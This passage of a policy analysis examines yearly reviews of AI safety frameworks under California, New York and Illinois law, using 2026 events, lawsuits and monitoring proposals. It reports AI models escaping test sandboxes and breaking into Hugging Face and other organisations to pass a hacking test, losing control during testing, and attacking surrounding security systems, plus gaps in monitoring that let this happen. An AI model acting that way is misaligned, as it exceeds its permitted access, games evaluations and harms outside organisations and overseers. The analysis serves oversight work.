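| The states' yearly reports | How many incidents developers reported | They are anonymous and combine all companies |
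| Employees | Whether anyone did the work | Few people know, and speaking is risky |

System cards are probably the most useful public source. A reader can take one rule from the framework, such as the test for a cyber threshold, and follow it through every card since the last review. If the test changed, the framework should have changed too, unless it already allowed for the change. If a company has to use a card to explain what a rule means, the rule probably needs rewriting. This will get easier in Illinois, where companies must provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, according to Morrison Foerster. A researcher could then use a short program to compare a year of reports.

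The states' own reports will help less. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, two California reports are due each year from 1 January 2027, one on critical safety incidents and one on reports from employees. New York's begin a year later. Readers of California's incident report won't learn whether all the incidents happened at one company.

Employees can confirm whether a review took place. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risks of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that their employer has violated the law. A missed review would count as a violation, even though it has no penalty of its own. The protection doesn't cover telling a journalist. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and people who use it get monthly updates on the investigation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). An employee who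 suffers retaliation can sue and recover lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois goes further by requiring quarterly summaries of such reports for officers and directors, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. So an employee in New York who knows that the review never happened has less reason to feel safe reporting it than one in California or Illinois.

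Regulators can ask for internal records, if the records still exist. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, fifteen attorneys general wrote to ask the company to preserve its internal reviews of the incident, its policies for testing models safely and any staff complaints about safeguards (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). None came from a state with a frontier AI law, and they relied on consumer-protection and privacy statutes. A similar letter sent before December could get a company to keep its notes from a yearly review, which no state law requires it to do.

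### What an empty review looks like

Suppose a company publishes its framework on 1 January 2026 and launches six models that year. On 30 December, it posts version 1.1 with a note that it has completed its annual review, updated some contact details and clarified the wording. A journalist could compare the new version with the year's public record.

| What happened in 2026 | What version 1.1 contains |
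|---|---|
| All six models scored almost perfectly on a test meant to show that a model is below the biological-weapons threshold | The same test |
| Newspapers reported in August that an agent had escaped from a test environment | The same two sentences on test environments |
| The company began selling agents that work unattended for days | Safeguards written for a chatbot |
| Two system cards explained how the company interprets its cyber threshold | The old wording of the threshold |
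| A standards body replaced a security standard that the framework cites | The old standard |

Any one of these could have an innocent explanation. For example, the company might have moved the harder biology test into an internal manual. But with all five, it is hard to believe that anyone compared the document with what had happened during the year. The journalist's best question is which test now shows that a model is below the biological threshold, and when the company adopted it.

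A thorough review can leave a framework unchanged. A company can show that it carried out a real review by publishing a dated note that names the people responsible, lists the test results and incidents they considered, and explains why each threshold still holds. A believable note would also admit some shortcomings. Anthropic's 2024 check of its own compliance was persuasive partly because it reported four shortfalls.

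A regulator with access to internal records should ask for the reviewers' instructions, the evidence they gathered, their drafts, any objections and the papers that went to the board. The dates of the work and the hours spent on it matter as much as the conclusions. If one person reviewed a framework of 160 commitments in a single eight-hour day, they had an average of three minutes for each. If every file dates from the last week of December, the company may have written the review to fit the deadline.

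### Disputes so far

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

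OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the system card.

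So the dispute depends on what one clause means and on whether the model had long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the clause didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks", although users can steer it as it works. That doesn't prove the Midas Project was right, but it shows why "long-range" needed a definition before the launch.

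If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's good faith might not be a defense. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only the ban on false statements, not the duty to follow the framework. An honest misreading could still reduce the fine, which depends on the severity of the violation.

A proper review would have found the unclear clause, and OpenAI could then have fixed it in the framework and published a justification. It explained itself in a system card instead. Anyone checking its next review can look for the clarification in the framework, but they would also have to decide which framework to read, because OpenAI has since written a separate one for state law.

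The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, and no finding on the complaint appears to have been made public. The state's later action against OpenAI concerned the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced the subpoena at the end of September and said the office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

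The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance statute, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

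OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major lab had found, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

The choice of older laws makes sense because the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The fines he requests are small by comparison, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could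 reach a much larger sum by counting the violations differently, particularly for misleading statements.

The case also suggests that a yearly review would be hard to examine from outside. If Bonta's account is right, even an attorney general with subpoenas and a famous incident to investigate couldn't get detailed internal records in the first weeks. A journalist asking about a routine review in December will probably get less.

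### Illinois' outside audit

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly audit by an independent third party. The requirement will apply to each company from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

Two law firms describe the auditor's task differently. Wilson Sonsini calls it an audit of compliance with the Act's requirements for frameworks, while Crowell & Moring describes auditors examining model risks and mitigations. Under the first description, an auditor could approve a company that faithfully follows a weak framework, but under the second, the auditor would also have to consider whether the safeguards suit the models. The first is probably safer to plan around, because the Act doesn't set a level of safety that companies must meet.

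Even the narrower audit should cover the yearly review, which is one of the Act's requirements for frameworks. An auditor would have to ask for proof that the review took place. The Act doesn't define a review, so the auditor would also have to decide whether an hour spent correcting job titles counts as one. California and New York don't require anyone outside the company to make that judgment.

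The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. According to DLA Piper (2026), the company must give the auditor access to all the materials needed, and the auditor must follow the company's security and confidentiality rules. The company then publishes a "high-level summary" of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

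| | Developer's yearly review | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The company | An independent third party |
| Main question | Does the framework need to change? | Did the company meet its obligations? |
| Power to change the framework | Yes | No |
| What the public sees | A new version, if there is a material change | A summary, every year |

An audit doesn't replace the review, because an auditor who finds an outdated threshold can't rewrite it. But audits may improve reviews, since staff are more likely to take notes if they expect an outsider to ask for them.

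If an auditor delivers the first report on 15 December 2028, the public may have to wait until 14 January 2029, the company's deadline for publishing its summary. By then, companies will have completed three rounds of reviews in California without any state requiring an outsider to check them. The summary may also reveal little, since the company publishes it and a "high-level" summary could be a single reassuring paragraph. An auditor can reduce that risk by including a short, quotable finding about the yearly review in the full report, which would be harder for the company to leave out of its summary.

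### Proposals for outside verifiers

State Senator Andrew Gounardes proposed a stricter model for New York in May 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a large developer would hire a third-party verifier every year to report on four matters:

- whether the company complied with its framework, and any instances where it didn't
- where the framework needs more clarity or detail before anyone can assess compliance
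- whether the company's redactions are lawful
- whether its public or official statements conflict with the verifier's findings

Under the second item, a verifier who had to list unclear clauses might have raised the question about long-range autonomy in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute before a launch depended on it. The verifier, not the company, would publish the summary within 60 days of finishing the report. The company couldn't make payment depend on the result. It would have to keep the full report for at least five years and show it unredacted to the state office or the attorney general on request.

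Under the bill, the verifier would check compliance with the framework, not with the statute, so a missed yearly review would appear in the report only if the framework required one. The bill would add a penalty for failing to comply with the verification requirement but not for failing to review the framework.

Under the bill, companies could choose their own verifiers until 2029, as long as they had no financial ties to them. After that, they could use only state-accredited verifiers, and the state would look for expertise in both corporate compliance and model safety. The bill went to the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology and doesn't seem to have become law, since New York's codified penalty section still has its wording from April. If it doesn't pass before the two-year session ends this December, a legislator will have to introduce it again.

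Two California measures deal with the people who would do such checking. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits over harm. That would encourage developers to seek outside scrutiny, but also to prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors working under state law to join a public register and given people a way to report misconduct. Neither 2025 text required a large frontier developer to have its yearly review audited. The text and status of both measures may have changed since.

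DLA Piper reports that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. A Virginia law, SB 384, orders a study of whether such a system would work.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, in their report for the Carnegie Endowment, describe the logic of SB 53 as "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The group urges California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system. For the yearly review, very little of this verification is in place, because the state receives no notice of a review and there is no stated penalty for missing one.

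Finding independent people to do the checking may be as hard as passing a law that requires it. The Carnegie report's contributors show how small the field is. Since working on the report, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI. An auditor who knows enough to recognise an outdated threshold may well have worked for the company that wrote it, or may hope to. New York's bill addresses this problem by letting the state bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for a period after they leave.

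## What a yearly review would have caught and missed in 2026

The events of 2026 allow a rough test of the yearly review. Suppose every large frontier developer reviewed its safety framework on 1 January 2026, the day California's duty began, and will do so again on 1 January 2027. For each event in between that was relevant to the frameworks, one can count the days until the next review and check whether another duty applied sooner.

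### The year's events

Most of the events concerned hacking. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber capability. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

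In July, the problem appeared at real companies as well as in simulations. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models taking an internal hacking test had left an environment that should have been isolated and entered Hugging Face's systems, looking for information that would help them pass. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face detected the activity and stopped it.

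Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Google have reported similar incidents, but these would test the same parts of a framework, so the table below includes only the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. By November, the Governor of California was referring to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and attacked outside platforms.

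Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for this model. It confirmed that level on 1 September and released the model two days later.

In the last quarter, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research, which it explained in a share-sale filing on 10 November. On 1 December, AISI published results from a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both solved in every run they completed (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

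In the table, "company threshold" means a rule in the developer's own policy that adds safeguards or outside checks once a model reaches a certain capability.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Part of a framework it tested | Days to 1 January 2027 | Other duty that applied first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI releases its first model treated as High in cyber | Thresholds, safeguards | 330 | Deployment report |
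| 7 April | Anthropic announces the first model to finish AISI's 32-step range | Capability tests | 269 | Deployment report, if customers had access |
| May | AISI finds that a newer version of the same model does better | Rules on when to test again | 215 to 245 | None in California, unless customers received the new version |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | Internal use, security, monitoring | 164 | Incident report under the EU Code, doubtful in California |
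| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three breaches | Internal use, security, monitoring | 155 | Incident report under the EU Code, doubtful in California |
| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out Critical for Astra | Thresholds, internal use | 147 | Company threshold |
| 1 September | OpenAI names Astra its first Critical model in cyber | Release decisions, safeguards | 122 | Deployment report, on 3 September |
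| 10 November | Anthropic explains why it has met its AI research threshold | Thresholds, internal use | 52 | Company threshold |
| 1 December | AISI reports that two models solved its hardest range | Capability tests | 31 | None in California |

The median wait is 155 days, or about five months. In seven of the nine cases, another duty applied or may have applied before the next yearly date. The exceptions are the May and December findings, which came from an outside tester after the developer had finished its own assessment. For those, the yearly review might be the first time California's law requires the company to look at the evidence. The EU Code treats important new evidence as a reason to update a Model Report, so a signatory would have to act sooner.

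In most of the seven cases, the first duty that applied did not require revisiting the framework. After July, the Code's trigger for serious incidents and near misses could have required a signatory to reassess its whole framework, while California left that to each company's own triggers.

California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident may also have kept the July events out of its incident reports. In November, the governor's expert panel recommended expanding incident reports and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The wider definition would matter more, because a shorter deadline doesn't affect events that companies needn't report. OpenAI and Anthropic support including cases where models get around safeguards or exceed their authority,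 according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on their proposals to the state.

The table also leaves out attacks by people using AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These attacks are relevant to any framework's assumptions about misuse, but a developer has nothing to report until it learns that its own model was involved.

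Many more models appeared than the table shows. Zvi Mowshowitz's November newsletter, *AI #195*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google, all recent launches. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 had equal scores on the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On AISI's simulated networks, models set at least three new records between the two yearly dates: Mythos Preview in April, its newer version in May, and the Astra models by December.

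### What reviewers could have seen in January

A review on 1 January 2026 might have prepared companies for some of what happened that year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already had a Critical level for cyber. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. With that threshold already defined, reviewers needed to predict when a model would cross it.

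Planning the year's safeguards in a January review would have been hard. On 1 January, OpenAI had not yet released a model it treated as High. It did so five weeks later and named its first Critical model 208 days after that, so both steps fell between two yearly reviews. A company that planned its safeguards in January and did not update them would have been badly unprepared by August.

OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February. On tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but the results suggest that launches drove the work more than a fixed schedule did.

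The gap in OpenAI's monitoring is a better example of what a January review could have found. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It hadn't monitored every training run and test in which a model could use tools. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the model that escaped was in the work OpenAI wasn't monitoring.

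A reviewer could have found this gap without a forecast by listing every place where a model had tools, marking the ones without a monitor, and asking why. The answer would probably have been that those models weren't capable enough to be dangerous, and a reviewer who believed that would have accepted the gap. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

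The computing power needed for wider monitoring would have been another reason to accept the narrower monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Before July, a reviewer who proposed using that much could have pointed only to a hypothetical accident. OpenAI announced the wider monitoring on 18 August, four weeks after disclosing the break-in. A yearly review might have found the problem earlier, but the incident gave managers a reason to commit the computing power to fix it.

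OpenAI promised a yearly review in the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, so one was due by about April 2026, three months before the break-in. If OpenAI carried it out, the review left most of the old text unchanged. Constantin reports that most of the framework still dated from December 2023 when OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the document. The company may have put its effort into the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May. Either way, this is the closest thing to a real test of the yearly interval in 2026, and it doesn't seem to have exposed the weakness that mattered.

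Forecasting was difficult even for specialists. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from a few months earlier, never solved it.

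This result is limited evidence about real attacks, because the simulated network had no human defenders and AISI tested the models without the safeguards that customers face. But the institute considers its results a minimum estimate of what the models can do. For a company's reviewers, AISI's wrong prediction of how long its test would last matters as much as the score. It is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a threshold will stay out of reach for the next 12 months.

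Launch reports are also limited to what a company has thought to measure. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 in June, before this test existed, so no launch report could have included the result. AISI's findings on Astra also appeared after its launch, 89 days later.

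### Slow changes that no event marks

By contrast, some problems build up without an incident, a launch or a newspaper story. Event triggers don't catch these because nobody can say what day they began. A yearly review at least requires someone to check for them. Several problems from 2026 are plausible examples, though somebody noticed most of them before January.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. ExploitBench had lost its value gradually, as models improved and its answers spread, and OpenAI replaced it because it was assessing a new model.

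AISI's simulated networks were becoming outdated in the same way. In April 2026, the institute warned that networks without defences would soon be so easy that they couldn't distinguish between the strongest models. Until April 2025, no model had completed any of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73%. A framework that relied on either test in January 2026 would have needed new tests within months, even if its wording was still accurate.

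A model can improve after its assessment. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step range in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems that no model had completed before, in three of ten. With so few attempts, some of the difference may be luck, but AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases". A company that tests a model only at launch will miss such changes. A yearly review would find them only if the reviewers ran new tests, and state law doesn't require them to.

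*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 14 September the Midas Project, the watchdog that had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework provides for rating each new model from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The rating determines which safeguards the model needs. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the Midas Project found no published ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

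OpenAI denies breaking the law. It used its Preparedness Framework to assess these models and says the framework remains the basis of its approach, while the newer document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replies that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of loss of control, the category most relevant to the July break-in.

Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI assigned the ratings. If it did and kept them private, the dispute is about whether it promised to publish them. If it never assigned them, it departed from its framework at three launches in a row. None of those launches would have looked like an incident, and each omission would have made the next seem more normal. An internal reviewer checking adherence could settle the question quickly by asking for the 12 ratings, four for each launch. The watchdog raised the question 109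 days before the assumed review date, but it had no power to see the files.

A yearly review is most useful here. Reviewers only need to compare a list of promises with what happened, without predicting anything or building a new test. Looking back over several launches shows a pattern that staff working on any one launch could miss.

**Staff reorganisations.** In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Whichever account is right, companies reorganise often, and a framework can still assign duties to people who have moved. A reorganisation isn't a critical safety incident and doesn't require a transparency report. Under the EU Code, it could justify an early assessment if it materially undermined adherence to the framework, but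 somebody would first have to notice that it had.

**Old assumptions about attackers.** After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reports. The advice was general, but it is relevant to AI developers, who must decide which attackers to protect their model weights against. If Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have not updated their February 2025 frameworks, the assumptions in them will be 23 months old in January 2027. A yearly review may conclude that the protections are still good enough, but no launch or incident report would have prompted the company to check them.

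Anthropic provides a more concrete sign of how weaknesses accumulate. Mathur reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considered representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Many of the issues may have been trivial, but they existed before anyone looked for them. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the wider security effort that included this work, and as far as outsiders can tell, no yearly deadline did either.

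The use of AI to build better AI has no obvious launch date. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development. Similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI followed in the same week as the article. Each month's change may look like ordinary progress, so a company can learn that it has crossed a threshold only by measuring repeatedly and comparing the results over time.

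Anthropic based its November announcement on models it expected to have, so no single launch or incident marked the crossing. A review on a fixed date doesn't depend on such an event, but a reviewer who looked in January 2026 and not again until January 2027 would have missed most of the year's evidence.

In these examples, a yearly review would have helped less than one might expect. OpenAI replaced the exhausted hacking test during ordinary work, AISI caught the improved version of Mythos Preview, and a watchdog noticed the missing ratings. A yearly review would still have served as a backstop if they had missed these problems. It is most useful for checking whether the company kept its promises and for finding old text that nobody has had a reason to open.

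OpenAI drew much the same distinction in a letter to Governor Newsom on 20 October. According to the Russian report, OpenAI proposed a yearly independent audit of whether companies follow their published rules and legal duties. Technical checks of models and safeguards would be separate, and would happen only if serious risks appeared during training, testing or internal use. OpenAI has an interest in limiting how often outsiders examine its models, and someone would still have to recognise a serious risk before a technical check began. Still, the division fits the year's record fairly well.

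### What one year can't show

Nine events in one year are a small sample, and 2026 was probably not a typical year. All but one of the events concern hacking, and none tests the parts of a framework that deal with biological or chemical weapons. Those safeguards may have worked, or their failures may be harder to see. An intrusion usually leaves a victim and logs, but there might be no victim or record when a model gives useful advice to a would-be poisoner.

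The table also includes only events that became public. Six of its nine rows rest mainly on what OpenAI or Anthropic said about their own models, and the other three on AISI's tests. Hugging Face's detection corroborates the July break-in, but outsiders can't easily check when OpenAI first had reason to suspect that Astra was approaching the Critical level. A company that says little would contribute few rows and look safer than it is. The table dates the Anthropic breaches to 30 July, when the public learned of them, but they went back to April. Counting from the start of April, the wait until the next yearly review would have been 275 days, not 155.

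Better evidence may come soon. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies, and notes that risks once hypothetical, such as models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases, are now documented. The state's first incident report should help. Newsom has also signed SB 813, the bill on independent assessors, but their work will come too late for the 2026 record.

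Hindsight makes it easy to say that a reviewer should have asked about unmonitored test runs, since a model later escaped from one. In January, the reviewer would have had dozens of other gaps to consider, most of which caused no trouble. The slow changes described above are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that somebody discovered. If a yearly review is mainly useful for finding problems that nobody else notices, the public record will understate its value.

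OpenAI's response to the July incident also makes it hard to separate the effect of a legal duty from that of bad publicity. The company paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run until 28 August and widened its monitoring. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections from research through internal use to public release. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that the company also asked California to strengthen SB 53, including by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. No yearly deadline forced these changes, and the law may not have forced them either. An incident without a famous victim might have produced a much weaker response.

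The waits also depend on the assumed review date. If every company's yearly review fell on 1 July, the median wait would rise from 155 days to 233, because six of the nine events happened in the second half of the year. The February launch would have waited 146 days instead of 330, but the Hugging Face break-in would have waited 345. A signatory to the EU Code that counted its first year from 2 August 2025 would have owed an assessment on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in and five days before the company announced that Astra might be Critical. That assessment could have covered what was learned in July almost at once, but the news about Astra would have waited nearly a year for the next assessment unless the signatory recognised it as a reason to start early.

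## Is a year the right interval?

Conditions can change and models can improve between yearly reviews. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of both, which helps in comparing a fixed yearly review with the alternatives.

### How long a change waits

If an event that affects a company's framework, such as the discovery of a new way around a safeguard, is equally likely on any day between two reviews, the average wait for the next review is half the interval. For yearly reviews, that is six months. The 2026 events had a median wait of 155 days, which is fairly close to that.

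Changes don't arrive evenly. If they come faster as the year goes on, more of them fall shortly before the next review and the average wait is shorter. But the formula covers only the wait before a review begins. If a company needs three months to carry out the review, agree on changes and put them into effect, the average delay is nine months with a yearly review, six with a review every six months and four and a half with a quarterly one. Reviewing four times as often only halves the delay, and the company would always be either carrying out a review or acting on one.

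### How far models move in the meantime

If a measured ability doubles every *d* months, then over an interval of *T* months it grows by a factor of:

growth = 2^(T/d)

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. Over METR's whole series, which goes back to 2019, the doubling time was 196 days. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports a doubling time of 4.2 months, using a stricter version of the measure that requires an 80% success rate.

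| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | 4.1 times | 2.0 times |
| About 4 months | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |

To limit growth between reviews to one doubling, a company would have to review its framework about every four months by AISI's figure, or every 89 days by METR's.

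These figures are uncertain. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, lowering its values for recent models by up to 20%, so 89 days is probably a little too short. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had reached that length by the spring. The measure therefore can't show whether the pace has held since then.

A measured ability can grow without an equal growth in risk. An eightfold rise in a model's time horizon, from ten minutes to 80, may make it no more useful to an attacker who needs days of skilled work, while an eightfold rise from two hours to 16 would take it past the eight-hour threshold in METR's template. The danger also depends on safeguards, on who can use the model and on what attackers could do without it. A time horizon based mostly on software tasks provides little evidence about biology.

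### The case for a yearly date

The staff analysis of SB 53 gave no reason for choosing a year, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon had all promised at least a yearly review before any state required one.

The simplest argument for a fixed deadline is that it is easy to check. An attorney general can tell whether twelve months have passed without judging how serious an incident was. No state requires companies to report when they did their review, so this advantage is mostly theoretical for now. A short, dated notice would be enough to fix that.

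A fixed review date also applies to a company that denies anything has gone wrong. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether one clause of a framework covered GPT-5.3-Codex, and they would probably have disagreed just as much about whether the launch should trigger a review.

Yearly reviews also fit companies' existing calendars. Illinois will require a yearly audit, and OpenAI proposed one to Newsom in October. Safeguards such as OpenAI's wider monitoring can be expensive, and a company that finishes its review just after the board approves next year's budget may have to wait a long time to fund what the review recommends. Companies should therefore finish the review a month or two before the board votes on the budget.

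The last argument is that reviews take staff time. A company's best safety researchers would probably do much of a framework review, which would leave them less time to make the models safer. Anthropic doubled its testing interval in 2024 because the shorter one had led to rushed work.

A simple model shows how to weigh that cost against the cost of delay. Let *C* be the cost of one review, *n* the number of relevant changes in a year and *H* the cost of leaving one change unexamined for a year. With an interval of *T* years, the total yearly cost is:

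C/T + nHT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2C/(nH)). Because of the square root, the interval should shrink more slowly than the pace of change rises. If a year was the right interval when a company faced two relevant changes a year, then six months is right when it faces eight, and four months when it faces 18. Nobody can measure *C* and *H* well enough to calculate an exact interval. The model also assumes that every review costs the same. Three months of changes should take less work to examine than twelve, which favors shorter intervals than the formula gives.

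In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. He was defending the three state laws as a whole, but a yearly review suits his argument well. The requirement "at least once per year" doesn't become outdated the way a capability threshold can, and a threshold written into a statute in 2025 could already be obsolete. The drawback is that such a general rule can't require very much.

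Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie Endowment report, describe a dilemma about evidence. If governments act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A yearly review helps with the first danger by letting companies revise their rules as evidence comes in. Whether it helps with the second depends on how much can go wrong in twelve months.

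### The case against it

One objection to a yearly review is that it comes too late. Dario Amodei seems to share this concern, although he was writing about checks on models, not reviews of frameworks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, including whether developers hold a model back when something looks wrong. His outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

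Defenders of yearly reviews can argue that the framework can wait for its annual review because launch reports, incident reports and internal-use summaries already cover individual models. That works if the framework is sound, but if a threshold or test is out of date, each launch report will repeat the mistake.

Another objection is that a fixed date encourages companies to treat the review as a formality. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation before the law took effect, pointed out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If nobody outside the company will ever read a review, its staff have little reason to do it well. Outside checking would help more than a shorter interval. A company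 that does one empty review a year would probably do four if the law required four, which would be no better and might be worse.

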